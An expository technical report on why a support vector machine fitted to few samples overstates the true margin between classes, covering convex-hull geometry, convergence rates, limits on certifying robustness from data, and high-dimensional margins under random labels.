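# Why a Support Vector Machine Fitted to Few Samples Overstates Class Separation, and What Follows for Robustness Guarantees

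## The margin in the sample, in the population and on new data

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method that sorts data points into two classes with a flat boundary. It learns the boundary from labelled training points. Among all the boundaries that separate the two classes of training points, it selects the one farthest from the nearest training point. That distance is the margin. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) traces the idea to 1965 work on separable classes and extends it to training data that no flat boundary can separate without errors.

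With few training points, a wide margin can badly overstate how far apart the two classes lie and how well the classifier's answers withstand small disturbances of the input. Both depend on points outside the training set, but the margin is measured only on the training points.

### The boundary and its margin

Each data point is a list x of d numbers, with a label y of +1 or −1. A linear boundary consists of the points where w·x + b = 0. Here w is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, in three a plane, in more a "hyperplane". The classifier predicts +1 where w·x + b is positive and −1 where it is negative. A labelled point has the signed distance

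y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖

from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The number is positive for a point on the correct side for its label and negative for a point on the wrong side. The slides of Stanford University's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* derive the formula by walking from x to the boundary along w, which stands at right angles to it, and solving for the length of the walk.

Many lines will usually separate two groups of training points. Stanford NLP's *Support vector machines* gives the intuition for preferring one in the middle of the empty space over one that passes close to some of the examples. The hard-margin SVM, which allows no training point inside the margin, turns this into an optimisation problem. As Hajnal (2026), in *An Iterative Geometric Approach to Optimizing Separating Hyperplanes*, sets it out, the task is to choose w and b so that the smallest signed distance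 among the n training points is as large as possible. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so the scale is free, and a convenient choice gives the nearest points y(w·x + b) = 1. Their distance is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i.

If any linear boundary separates the training points, this problem has exactly one solution. The support vectors are the training points that meet their constraint with equality. They lie on the two edges of the margin and determine the boundary, so deleting all the other training points and refitting gives the same boundary. Hajnal notes that in the simplest case there is one support vector from each class, while at the other extreme every training point is a support vector.

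Cortes and Vapnik define the margin as the full width of the empty strip between the classes, 2/‖w‖. In this report, it is half that width, the distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary to the nearest training point. Published margins may therefore differ by a factor of two because definitions vary.

### Convex hulls

The same solution has a geometric description. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In the plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) proves that a linear boundary separates two groups of training points exactly when their hulls do not meet, and that the distance between the hulls is then twice the margin. In *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, Crisp and Burges describe the boundary as bisecting the shortest segment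 that joins the two hulls.

Let p and q be the ends of that shortest segment. Every separating boundary passes between p and q, and its distances from the two add up to no more than the length of the segment. The smaller distance is therefore at most half the length, and only the perpendicular bisector attains that half. *On the Separability of Stochastic Geometric Objects, with Applications* (2016) uses this argument to establish that the solution is unique. The other training points are at least as far from the bisector as p and q are. If some point s in the hull of p's class were closer to the bisector than p is, the hull would contain the whole segment from p to s, and a point on that segment near p would be closer to q than p is, which is impossible because p and q are the closest pair.

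If the hulls of the two classes' training points meet, the hard-margin problem has no solution. The soft-margin SVM lets training point i fall short of its constraint by an amount ξᵢ ≥ 0 and adds a penalty C·Σξᵢ to the quantity it minimises. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000), in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, show that this is equivalent to finding the closest points of two reduced hulls, which are shrunk away from outliers. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, prove that on separable training data the soft-margin solution equals the hard-margin one whenever C exceeds 2/G², where G is the distance between the hulls. As C approaches 0, however, 1/‖w‖ grows without limit and the strip widens to include training points. The margin of a soft-margin fit therefore can't be interpreted as a measure of separation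 without knowing C and how many points lie inside the strip.

### Three distances on one example

Suppose the positive class is uniformly distributed over the rectangle 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3, and the negative class over its mirror image, −3 ≤ x₁ ≤ −1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3. The two classes are equally common. The training sample has only four points: (2, 3) and (3, 2) from the positive class, and (−2, 0) and (−3, 1) from the negative.

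The *sample margin*, written γ̂, is the distance from the fitted hard-margin boundary to the nearest training point. The shortest segment between the two hulls runs from (−2, 0) to (2, 3) and has length 5, so γ̂ = 2.5. The fitted line is the perpendicular bisector of that segment, with w = (0.32, 0.24) and b = −0.36. The margin also equals 1/‖w‖ = 1/0.4 = 2.5. The other two training points lie 2.7 from the line and do not affect it.

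*Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) defines the population's *true margin*, γ, as the largest distance that a linear boundary can keep from every point the population can produce, with both classes on their correct sides. In the example, γ = 1. The vertical line x₁ = 0 keeps a distance of 1, and no line does better because the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are only 2 apart.

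The *smallest signed distance of the fitted boundary over the population* is the smallest signed distance from any point in the population to the line fitted to the sample. The fitted line slants and cuts off a small corner of each rectangle. At the corner (1, 0) of the positive class the signed distance is (0.32 − 0.36)/0.4 = −0.1, and at the corner (−1, 3) of the negative class it is also −0.1. The classifier therefore misclassifies some points, even though its sample margin is 2.5 and the classes are separable with a positive margin.

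The order 2.5, 1, −0.1 holds for any separable population, apart from ties. The sample margin is at least as large as the population margin, which is at least as large as the fitted boundary's worst case. This follows from the geometry of the hulls. Only the sample margin can be computed from training data, since the other two require knowledge of the population.

A worst case can also be too pessimistic, since it may depend on points that hardly ever occur. In the example, only one new point in 576 falls on the wrong side of the fitted line. *Coverage* accounts for such frequencies by measuring the share of new points whose signed distance from a boundary is at least a given radius. For the fitted line, coverage is 11% at a radius of 2.5 (the sample margin) and 79% at a radius of 1 (the true margin). Covering 95% of new points requires a radius no larger than 0.44.

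### What "true class separation" can mean

A claim that an SVM overstates class separation requires a definition of the true separation. At least three definitions are in use, and they can give different results for the same population.

For a linear boundary, the true margin is half the distance between the convex hulls of the sets of points that the two classes can produce. The hulls can overlap even when the classes share no points, as when one class forms a ring around the other. No line then separates the classes, and the true margin counts as 0.

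Another measure is the radius that the best linear boundary achieves at a stated coverage, such as 95%. Because this measure ignores a fixed share of the worst points, it does not depend on the outermost edge of either class.

The distance between the class means is the easiest to estimate, but it leaves out how widely each class scatters around its mean.

A sample can have a positive margin even when the classes overlap. Carmichael and Marron drew 20 points from each of two normal (Gaussian) distributions in the plane, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and means 4 apart. The 40 points were linearly separable, so the sample margin was positive. The true margin is 0 because a Gaussian gives some probability to every region of the plane, so any line will eventually have points on the wrong side if enough are drawn.

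Such points are rare, though. The signed distance of a new point from the line halfway between the means follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The line classifies 97.7% of new points correctly, and 95% of them lie at least 0.36 from it on the correct side. A user who can accept failures on 5% of inputs therefore has a usable radius, even though the true margin is 0. No radius is usable if 99% of inputs must be safe, since more than 1% of points are already on the wrong side. A separable sample is also weak evidence that the classes themselves are separable, because this one fixed line classifies all of 40 random points correctly about 40% of the time, and a learner can search every other line as well.

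The rectangles of the earlier example also have means 4 apart, which allows a direct comparison.

| Population | Distance between class means | True margin | Radius at 95% coverage, best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rectangles | 4 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Two Gaussians, standard deviation 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Two Gaussians, standard deviation 2 | 4 | 0 | none (16% misclassified) |

The appropriate measure depends on the claim. A guarantee for every possible input requires the true margin, while a guarantee for most inputs requires a radius and the share of inputs it covers. The distance between class means supports neither without more information about spread. Bhattacharjee and colleagues criticise earlier theory for its choice of population. Most of that theory assumed classes that overlap or nearly touch, whereas in their view many tasks that call for robustness have well-separated classes. The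 number of samples a learner needs differs between the two cases.

### Certified radius and robust loss

Robustness research studies how a classifier's predictions respond when someone, or noise, shifts an input slightly. *Robust Privacy* (2026) defines a *certified radius* at a given input as a distance within which the classifier's prediction provably does not change. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that for neural networks, the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is hard to compute, and certificates are lower bounds on it. For a linear classifier, the exact distance is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. This formula does not include the true label, so a wrong prediction can also have a valid certificate.

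Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the *robust loss* at radius r as the share of new points that the classifier either gets wrong or would get wrong after some shift of length at most r. For a linear boundary, ignoring points at a distance of exactly r, this is the share of points with a signed distance below r, or 1 minus the coverage. In the rectangle example, the robust loss at radius 1 is 21% for the fitted line and 0% for the vertical line.

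Learning theory offers a guarantee based on the sample margin, but it concerns the error rate. Worrell proves in *Lecture 10* of a course on computational learning theory that, with high probability, the error rate of a hard-margin SVM stays below a bound whose main term is 4R‖w‖/√n, where R is the largest distance of any data point from the origin. A larger margin means a smaller ‖w‖ and a lower bound. The theorem assumes that some linear classifier makes no errors on the population, so it does not apply to the Gaussians. The bound also needs many samples to be informative. For the four training points above, with the origin moved onto the fitted line, the main term alone is about 2.7, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Even a low error rate does not determine how far the correctly classified points lie from the boundary, and a claim of robustness depends on that distance.

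## Why the sample margin cannot fall below the true margin

Every training point comes from the population, so the convex hull of the positive training points lies inside the hull of all possible positive points, and the same holds for the negative class. Any pair of points from the two sample hulls is also a pair from the two population hulls, so the sample hulls cannot be closer together than the population hulls. Each margin is half the distance between its two hulls, so the true margin γ is at most the sample margin γ̂.

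A similar argument yields the whole ordering. For any boundary B, let s(B) be the smallest signed distance over the training points and p(B) the smallest over the population. A minimum over more points can only be lower, so p(B) ≤ s(B) for every B. Write B̂ for the fitted boundary, which maximises s, and B* for the boundary that maximises p. Then

p(B̂) ≤ p(B*) = γ ≤ s(B*) ≤ s(B̂) = γ̂.

If the classes overlap, no boundary has a positive p, and the ordering p(B̂) ≤ γ ≤ γ̂ still holds with γ = 0.

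These inequalities hold for every sample, even if the training points are not independent or representative. A training set made up entirely of the hardest cases still has γ̂ ≥ γ, provided the population can produce each of them. Unlike the error of a sample average, which can be positive or negative, the error in γ̂ is never negative, so averaging the margins of many small samples doesn't cancel it.

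### Overstated separation and misplaced boundary

The distance between what the training data show and what the fitted boundary achieves is the sum of two errors:

γ̂ − p(B̂) = (γ̂ − γ) + (γ − p(B̂)).

The difference γ̂ − γ is the amount by which the sample overstates the separation between the classes. The difference γ − p(B̂) is how much worse the fitted line does on the population than the best line would, because the fitted line is misplaced. In the four-point example with the rectangles, these differences are 1.5 and 1.1, for a total of 2.6.

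The sample margin can be only slightly too large even when the fitted line is badly misplaced. If the closest training points in the same two rectangles are (1, 1.75) and (−1, 1.25), with all the others well behind them, the sample margin is 1.03, only 3% above the true margin of 1. But the fitted line tilts by about 14 degrees, so the signed distance at the corners (1, 0) and (−1, 3) is only 0.61. For a small tilt, the increase in the sample margin is proportional to the square of the angle, while the decrease in distance at the far corners is proportional to the angle itself.

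### Adding samples

For boundaries that pass through the origin, *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) describes hard-margin training as a search among weight vectors. Each training point rules out every weight vector on one side of a plane, and the solution is the remaining vector closest to the origin. Adding a point can only shrink the remaining region, so ‖w‖ cannot decrease and the margin 1/‖w‖ cannot increase. The same holds for boundaries that need not pass through the origin, because a new point can only enlarge the hull of its class and so cannot increase the distance between the hulls.

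The margin stays the same if the new point lies on its own side of the boundary and outside the strip. Otherwise the old solution violates the new constraint, and the margin falls or the sample stops being separable. This applies to a single sample as it grows. Of two unrelated samples, the larger can have the wider margin, although on average it has a narrower margin.

The fitted boundary's worst case, meaning its smallest signed distance over the population, does not improve so steadily. Suppose the classes occupy the intervals [0.1, 1] and [−1, −0.1], and the nearest training points are at 0.4 and −0.4. The boundary is at 0, the best possible position, and its worst case is 0.1. If a new positive point arrives at 0.2, the sample margin falls from 0.4 to 0.3, which is closer to the true margin of 0.1. But the boundary moves to −0.1, the edge of the negative class, so the worst case drops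 to 0.

For boundaries through the origin, the same picture limits how bad the misplacement can be. Let u be the sample's solution and u* the population's. The vector u* satisfies every constraint of the sample, and u is the closest point to the origin in a convex region that contains u*. The angle at u between the origin and u* is therefore at least 90 degrees, and so

‖u* − u‖² ≤ ‖u*‖² − ‖u‖² = 1/γ² − 1/γ̂².

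If no data point lies farther than R from the origin, replacing u* with u lowers y(u·x) by at most R‖u* − u‖. Since y(u*·x) is at least 1 for every point of the population, the fitted boundary's worst case is at least

γ̂ · (1 − R·√(1/γ² − 1/γ̂²)).

For the tilted line above, with the origin moved to (0, 1.5) and R = 3.35, the bound guarantees 0.19, and the actual value is 0.61. The bound shows that the misplacement vanishes as γ̂ approaches γ, but the square root makes it vanish more slowly than the overstatement. The bound also depends on γ, so nobody can compute it from a sample alone.

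### The one-dimensional case

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) notes that, for points on a line, the hard-margin boundary is the midpoint between the smallest positive training point and the largest negative one. The sample margin is half the gap between them.

Let the positive class be uniform on [γ, 1] and the negative class uniform on [−1, −γ], with m training points from each. The smallest positive point is more than t away from the edge γ only if all m points are, which has probability (1 − t/(1 − γ))^m. Adding up this probability over all t from 0 to 1 − γ gives the mean distance from the edge, (1 − γ)/(m + 1). The negative class contributes the same amount on its side, so

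expected sample margin = γ + (1 − γ)/(m + 1).

The same two distances determine how far the boundary is misplaced. If the nearest positive point is a distance a from its edge and the nearest negative point a distance b, then the sample margin is γ + (a + b)/2, the boundary lies at (a − b)/2, and its worst-case margin is γ − |a − b|/2. When a and b are equal, the boundary is correctly placed, but the sample margin still exceeds γ by a. The average misplacement is (1 − γ)·m/((m + 1)(2m + 1)), which approaches half the average overstatement as m grows. For γ = 0.1, the expected values are as follows.

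| Points per class, m | Sample margin | True margin | Worst case of the fitted boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.1 | −0.050 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.118 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.102 | 0.1 | 0.099 |

With five points per class, the sample margin is on average two and a half times the true margin. It varies widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.09, but only about 0.6% of samples have a margin within 0.01 of the true one, because that requires both classes to have a training point very close to the edge.

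### How fast the excess shrinks

The excess γ̂ − γ shrinks quickly if much of the probability lies close to the facing edges of the classes. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* gives an extreme example. In one group of data points, half the points are negative and lie exactly at −ε, while the positive half is spread uniformly over [ε, 1 + ε]. An SVM trained on n points from this group (with n at least 21 and ε below 1/(2n)) has an expected error rate of at least 1/(8n). A second group is the mirror image of the first. In an equal mixture of the two, a quarter of all points lie exactly at each facing edge. The fitted boundary is perfect once the sample contains a point from each edge, so the expected error rate is at most 2·(3/4)ⁿ. With 40 training points, the expected error rate is at most 0.002% for the mixture and at least 0.3% for the single group.

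In more than one dimension, the relevant part of each class is a cap, the slice within a height h of the edge that faces the other class, cut parallel to the best boundary. The sample hull falls short of the edge by more than h exactly when the cap contains no training point. Brunel (2015), in *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric*, writes the probability of this as (1 − mass of the cap)^m for m independent points. If the mass is at least a constant times h^α for small h, the expected shortfall is at most of order m^(−1/α). Measured perpendicular to the best boundary, the gap between the sample hulls exceeds 2γ by the sum of the two shortfalls. The hulls are at least as far apart as the gap in any single direction, and the sample margin is half the distance between them, so its expected excess over γ is at least the average of the two expected shortfalls.

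For two balls of radius 1, each filled uniformly, the exponent follows from elementary geometry. At depth x below the surface, the ball's cross-section has a radius of about √(2x), so its (d − 1)-dimensional volume grows like x^((d−1)/2). Adding up the cross-sections to depth h gives the cap of height h a mass of order h^((d+1)/2). The cap typically contains a sample point once m times its mass reaches about 1, when h is of order m^(−2/(d+1)).

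With 100 points per class in the plane, the two shortfalls alone make the sample margin exceed the true margin by at least 0.059 on average. With 10,000 points per class, the average excess is at least 0.0027. In ten dimensions, these lower bounds are 0.34 and 0.13. A hundredfold increase in data reduces the shortfall by a factor of 22 in two dimensions but only 2.5 in ten. If the true margin between the two balls is 1, an SVM trained on 10,000 points per class in ten dimensions still overstates it by at least 13% on average.

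The worst shortfall over all directions is somewhat larger. *Random approximation of convex bodies in Hausdorff metric* (Prochno, Schütt and colleagues, 2024) summarises known results on the largest distance between a convex body and the hull of n random points inside it. For smooth bodies the upper bound is of order (log n / n)^(2/(d+1)), and Brunel proves that no method of estimating a smooth body from such points can avoid the logarithm. The margin between two balls, however, has no logarithmic factor. Tilting the direction by an angle θ reduces the population gap by an order of θ², so a shortfall of height h can only compensate for tilts up to about √h. A cap of height h is itself about √h wide, so only a few caps matter, and the excess remains of order n^(−2/(d+1)).

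The rate for balls lies between the rates for flat sides and corners. If two boxes face each other with full flat sides, a cap's mass is proportional to h, so the excess falls like 1/n, as it does on the line. If two corners face each other, the mass is of order h^d, so the excess falls like n^(−1/d). Prochno and colleagues cite the geometer Bárány for the same rate in the worst direction of a polytope.

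| Shape facing the other class | Mass of a cap of height h | Excess falls like | More data needed to halve the excess, d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat side | h | 1/n | 2 times | 2 times |
| Ball | h^((d+1)/2) | n^(−2/(d+1)) | 2.8 times | 45 times |
| Corner | h^d | n^(−1/d) | 4 times | 1,024 times |

Real classes rarely fill their region evenly, and Brunel's results cover two departures that slow convergence. If the density falls to zero at the surface of a ball in proportion to the distance from the surface, the exponent (d + 1)/2 becomes (d + 3)/2, and halving the excess in ten dimensions takes about 90 times as much data. Dropping features may not speed up convergence. If the original data fill a ball in ten dimensions and the SVM uses only two of the coordinates, each cap in the plane holds the same small share of the data as the matching cap of the ball, so the excess still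 shrinks at the ten-dimensional rate.

All these rates apply as n grows with d fixed. With fewer points than dimensions, the sample margin still cannot fall below the true margin, but we cannot use these rates to estimate the difference between them.

### Error rates converge much faster

An SVM can quickly learn to separate two classes without error while its sample margin is still too wide, because any boundary inside the gap between the classes makes no errors. In the one-dimensional example with γ = 0.1, the fitted boundary misclassifies part of the population in 25% of samples with five points per class, but in only about three samples in a million with 50. With 50 points per class, the sample margin is still 18% too large on average.

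In *Convergence of Large Margin Separable Linear Classification*, Zhang (2000) proves that the expected error rate can fall exponentially in n. The proof concerns the soft-margin SVM, which minimizes the average of the penalties ξᵢ plus λ · ½‖w‖², where λ = 1/(nC). As λ approaches 0, the solution for the whole population approaches the population's hard-margin boundary, so at some small positive λ it already separates the classes with a positive margin. Because of this margin, a sample solution close enough to the population's makes no errors. For that fixed λ, the probability that the two solutions differ by more than a given amount falls exponentially in n. Zhang notes that the method does not apply directly to the hard-margin SVM.

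The speed of the exponential decay depends on what Zhang calls the "robustness" of the distribution, meaning the absence of rare, unusual points. This has nothing to do with shifted inputs. Zhang gives a two-dimensional example with boundaries through the origin. Each data point, multiplied by its label, is (1, 0) with probability 1 − q and (−1, 1) with probability q. A sample that contains both kinds gives w = (1, 2) and the true margin, 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A sample with only the common kind gives w = (1, 0) and a margin of 1, but this boundary misclassifies the rare points, which lie at a signed distance of −1 from it. If q = 0.01, 37% of samples of size 100 contain no rare point. Setting q = 1/n shows that for every n there is a population for which the expected error rate is at least about 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.72. The older theory's rate of 1/n is therefore the best that the margin alone can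 guarantee.

Zhang concludes that a sample may well miss the outliers but will generally show the margin. The example does not support the claim about the margin. In the 37% of samples with no rare point, the absence of those points also makes the observed margin more than twice the true one.

Later work still proves fast rates and states the condition on rare points explicitly. *A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM* (Cabannes and Vigogna, 2022) proves exponential convergence even where labels near the boundary are almost random. It assumes that every small ball of radius ε around a possible data point has probability at least a constant times ε^k, for some fixed power k. This rules out regions with arbitrarily little probability.

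Hanneke and Kontorovich bound the error rate of the hard-margin SVM itself, for boundaries through the origin. With probability at least 1 − δ, either the sample is not separable or the error rate is at most

(648/n) · (r²/γ̂² + log(1/δ)),

where r is the largest distance of any training point from the origin. Unlike the theorem from Worrell's lecture, this one does not assume that the population is separable, and it uses the sample margin, overstated as that may be. A wide sample margin is thus real evidence of a low error rate. The constant is large: for r/γ̂ = 2 and 95% confidence, the bound reaches 4.5% only at about 100,000 samples. And since it allows errors on a small share of new points, it is compatible with a true margin of 0.

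### Regions the sample misses

Zhang's example points to a general limit. If a region near the boundary has probability ε, a sample of n independent points misses it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, a sample of 1,000 points has a 37% chance of missing the region, and a 95% chance of drawing at least one point from it takes about 3,000 points, or roughly 3/ε.

No method can therefore compute a useful lower bound on γ from data alone. Suppose a rule turns n training points into a number L and guarantees, for every possible population, that L ≤ γ in at least 95% of samples. Let P be any population, and let Q be a population that behaves like P with probability 1 − ε and otherwise produces a positive point at the edge of the negative class. The true margin of Q is 0, so L can be positive in at most 5% of samples from Q. But a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of those samples contain no such point and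 look exactly like samples from P. The probability that L is positive on a sample from P is therefore at most 0.05/(1 − ε)ⁿ. This holds for every ε above 0, so the probability is at most 5%. The rule must return 0 or less in at least 95% of samples from P, however far apart the classes are.

The same obstacle occurs elsewhere in statistics. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, recall a 1956 result of Bahadur and Savage. Without any restriction on the distribution, a valid test that the mean exceeds a given value is no more likely to detect a true excess than to raise a false alarm. This is because a tiny probability of a very distant value can change the mean substantially while hardly affecting any finite sample. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, shows that for some properties only one-sided statements are possible. For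 example, data can establish that a distribution has at least three peaks, but in general they can't set an upper limit on the number, since further peaks may be too small to see.

The true margin is always at most the sample margin (γ ≤ γ̂). A sample margin can therefore be used to disprove a claim of robustness, but not to prove one. If γ̂ = 0.2, no linear classifier has a robust loss of zero at radius 0.3 on that population. A margin that stays the same as the sample grows doesn't help to prove robustness either. In Zhang's example, the margin stays at exactly 1 however many common points are added, and drops to 0.45 when the first rare point is added.

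A lower bound on the true margin requires an assumption about the unseen part of the population, much as Zhu and Duchi avoid the impossibility for averages by assuming that the data cannot be negative. In the one-dimensional example, suppose that the stretch of length h next to each facing edge holds at least h/0.9 of its class's probability, as it does for the uniform distribution. With 50 points per class, both shortfalls are then below 0.066 in at least 95% of samples, which gives γ ≥ γ̂ − 0.066. For a typical sample margin of 0.118, the lower bound is about 0.05. The bound's quality depends entirely on the assumption, and a sample with no points near the edge can't confirm it.

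### Where the ordering fails or changes meaning

When the sample is separable, the hard-margin solution incurs no slack penalty in a soft-margin SVM, so the soft-margin ‖w‖ can't be larger than the hard-margin one. With correctly labelled data from a separable population, 1/‖w‖ is therefore at least γ̂, which is at least γ, so it overstates the true margin at least as much as γ̂ does. However, 1/‖w‖ can be larger or smaller than the value the same training would produce on the whole population. Suppose positive points lie at 1 and 0.5 with equal probability, negative points are their mirror images, the boundary stays at 0 and λ = 0.2. Training on the whole population gives 1/‖w‖ = 0.8. A sample in which 60% of the points are the near ones gives 0.67, and one with 40% gives 1. Both are above the true margin of 0.5.

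A mislabelled training point may lie outside the convex hull of the class it is assigned to, and then the proof no longer applies. Suppose the classes lie on [0.1, 1] and [−1, −0.1], the smallest correctly labelled positive point is at 0.2, and a point at 0.15 is mislabelled as negative. The sample margin is then 0.025, a quarter of the true one. If there were also a positive point below 0.15, the sample would not be separable at all. Counting the labelling errors as part of the population makes the sample margin at least the true margin again, but if such errors can occur anywhere, the true margin of that population is 0. Artificial training points cause the same problem if they lie outside the region that real data can occupy.

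**Distribution shift.** The sample margin γ̂ cannot fall below the true margin of the population that produced the sample. If the classifier is later used on a different population, this is guaranteed only if the new population can still produce all the training points. If the new population only adds possible inputs, γ̂ remains too high, perhaps by more than before. A filter that removes difficult inputs can leave γ̂ below the true margin. In the example above, if an inspection step discards everything between −0.5 and 0.5, the true margin on the remaining inputs is 0.5, while an SVM trained on 50 unfiltered points per class has a sample margin of only about 0.12.

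Practitioners often divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training sample before fitting an SVM. If they apply that same scale to the population, the sample margin still cannot fall below the true margin. It can if they divide the sample margin by the sample's standard deviation and the true margin by the population's. For example, classes uniform on [0.1, 1] and [−1, −0.1] have a population standard deviation of 0.61 and a true margin of 0.1, or 0.164 standard deviations. The sample −1, −0.11, 0.11, 1 has a larger margin of 0.11, but its standard deviation is 0.71, so its rescaled margin is only 0.155. Adding points at −0.2 and 0.2 leaves the original margin unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.59, which raises the rescaled margin to 0.186. Margins from samples of different sizes are therefore comparable only on a common scale.

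## Margins produced by noise when dimensions outnumber samples

Genetic and imaging data often have far more dimensions than samples. *Support vector machine and its bias correction in high-dimension, low-sample-size settings* (Nakayama, Yata and Aoshima, 2017) uses a colon cancer data set with 2,000 gene measurements per tissue sample but only 40 samples from tumours. In such data a linear boundary can separate the training points under any labelling, usually with a wide margin. The convergence rates for a fixed number of dimensions d do not apply here.

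### Nearly orthogonal points

Suppose n points in d dimensions have coordinates that are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The squared length of each point is a sum of d squares and is close to σ²d. The product xᵢ·xⱼ of two different points is a sum of d terms that are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, and its typical size is σ²√d. The cosine of the angle between the two points is therefore typically about 1/√d in magnitude. In 1,000 dimensions that is 0.03, and the angle typically differs from 90 degrees by less than two degrees.

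Suppose coin tosses decide the labels, and take the boundary through the origin with w = Σyᵢxᵢ, the sum of all points multiplied by their labels. For any training point, y(w·x) consists of the point's own squared length, σ²d, and a contribution from the other points, of typical size σ²√(nd). The length of w is about σ√(nd). Dividing by it gives the point's signed distance from the boundary:

σ√(d/n), give or take about σ.

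For 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, each point's signed distance from the boundary is 3.2σ ± σ, so nearly all the points lie on their correct sides. Each point shifts w in a direction that increases its own distance, and barely affects the other points' distances because they are almost at right angles to it. This holds for any labels. An SVM produces an even larger margin because it evens out the distances, which raises the smallest one.

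### Cover's threshold

With at most d points, none of them a weighted sum of the others, separation is certain. The n equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have d unknowns and always have a solution. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates, extends this to any n. If the points are in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent, boundaries through the origin can separate exactly

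2 · Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1,

of the 2ⁿ possible labellings, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random labels are separable. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) identifies it as a cumulative binomial probability. It equals the chance of at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses.

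When n = 2d, the chance that a hyperplane through the origin can separate n randomly labeled points in general position in d dimensions is exactly one half. In ten dimensions, the chance is 91% for 15 points and 3% for 30. The transition sharpens as d grows. A normal approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, gives 99% for 1,900 points in 1,000 dimensions and 1.5% for 2,100. A boundary that need not pass through the origin has one more adjustable number, so its chance is one half at n = 2(d + 1).

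The theorem also shows when separability is evidence that labels are related to the inputs. The 40 points that Carmichael and Marron drew in the plane would be separable under coin-toss labels with a probability of about 1.4 in a billion. Their separability therefore rules out labels unrelated to the inputs, even though the distributions of the two classes overlap. In 39 or more dimensions, 40 points in general position are separable under any labels, so their separability is not evidence of such a relation.

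### The margin of random labels

Cover's theorem covers only a margin of zero. According to *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024), the physicist Elizabeth Gardner first calculated how many random points a linear classifier can separate with a given positive margin. Let κ be the sample margin divided by σ. If n and d grow in a fixed ratio, κ settles at the solution of

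E[(κ − Z)₊²] = d/n,

where Z is a standard normal number, E is the average over Z, and the subscript + means that negative values count as 0. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) derives an equivalent formula by Gardner's method, and *Tractability from overparametrization* (2021) gives this one for Gaussian inputs with random labels. Gardner's "replica method" came from the physics of disordered magnets and was not rigorous. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, credit later mathematicians with the proof.

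Along a direction chosen without regard to the labels, the signed distances of the training points are standard normal, in units of σ. A point at distance Z falls short of the desired margin κ by (κ − Z)₊, which is zero when Z is at least κ. The squared shortfalls of n points add up to about n·E[(κ − Z)₊²]. Adjusting the boundary in d dimensions can make up a total squared shortfall of about d. The formula gives the widest possible margin as the κ at which these two totals are equal.

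The average is (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ), where Φ(κ) is the probability that Z is below κ and φ is the normal density. At κ = 0 it equals 1/2, which reproduces Cover's threshold. Above κ = 2 almost every point contributes, so the average is close to κ² + 1 and the margin is about √(d/n − 1). The points that fell short end up exactly on the edge of the margin, so a fraction Φ(κ) of the training points are support vectors.

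| d/n | Points in 1,000 dimensions | Sample margin, in units of σ | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 68% |
| 1.92 | 520 | 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 200 | 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 50 | 20 | 7 | 100% |

A hundred randomly labelled points in 1,000 dimensions have a margin of about three standard deviations, even though both classes come from the same distribution. Their true margin is 0, and no classifier can do better than guessing. The measured margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows. It is still two standard deviations with 200 points, and the sample typically stops being separable only at around 2,000 points.

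### Labels that carry a signal

Real labels usually depend on the inputs to some extent. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) studied this case for boundaries through the origin in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*. Their inputs are Gaussian, with independent coordinates and σ = 1 in the simplest model. The label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βt)), where t = θ·x is the input's component along a fixed direction θ. The labels are coin tosses at β = 0 and nearly deterministic when β is large. Points on either side of the best boundary can carry either label, so the true margin is 0 for every β.

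Their Corollary 2.1 gives the limits of the margin and the error rate when n and d grow in a fixed ratio. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the fitted w and θ. The limiting margin is the largest κ for which some c between 0 and 1 satisfies

E[(κ − c·yt − √(1 − c²)·Z)₊²] ≤ (1 − c²)·d/n.

This is the random-label balance with one addition. Turning w towards θ helps on the left side, since y and t mostly have the same sign, but hurts on the right side, since it leaves less freedom to fit the individual training points. For coin-toss labels the best choice is c = 0, which gives the earlier formula. The c that gives the largest margin also determines the error rate on new points.

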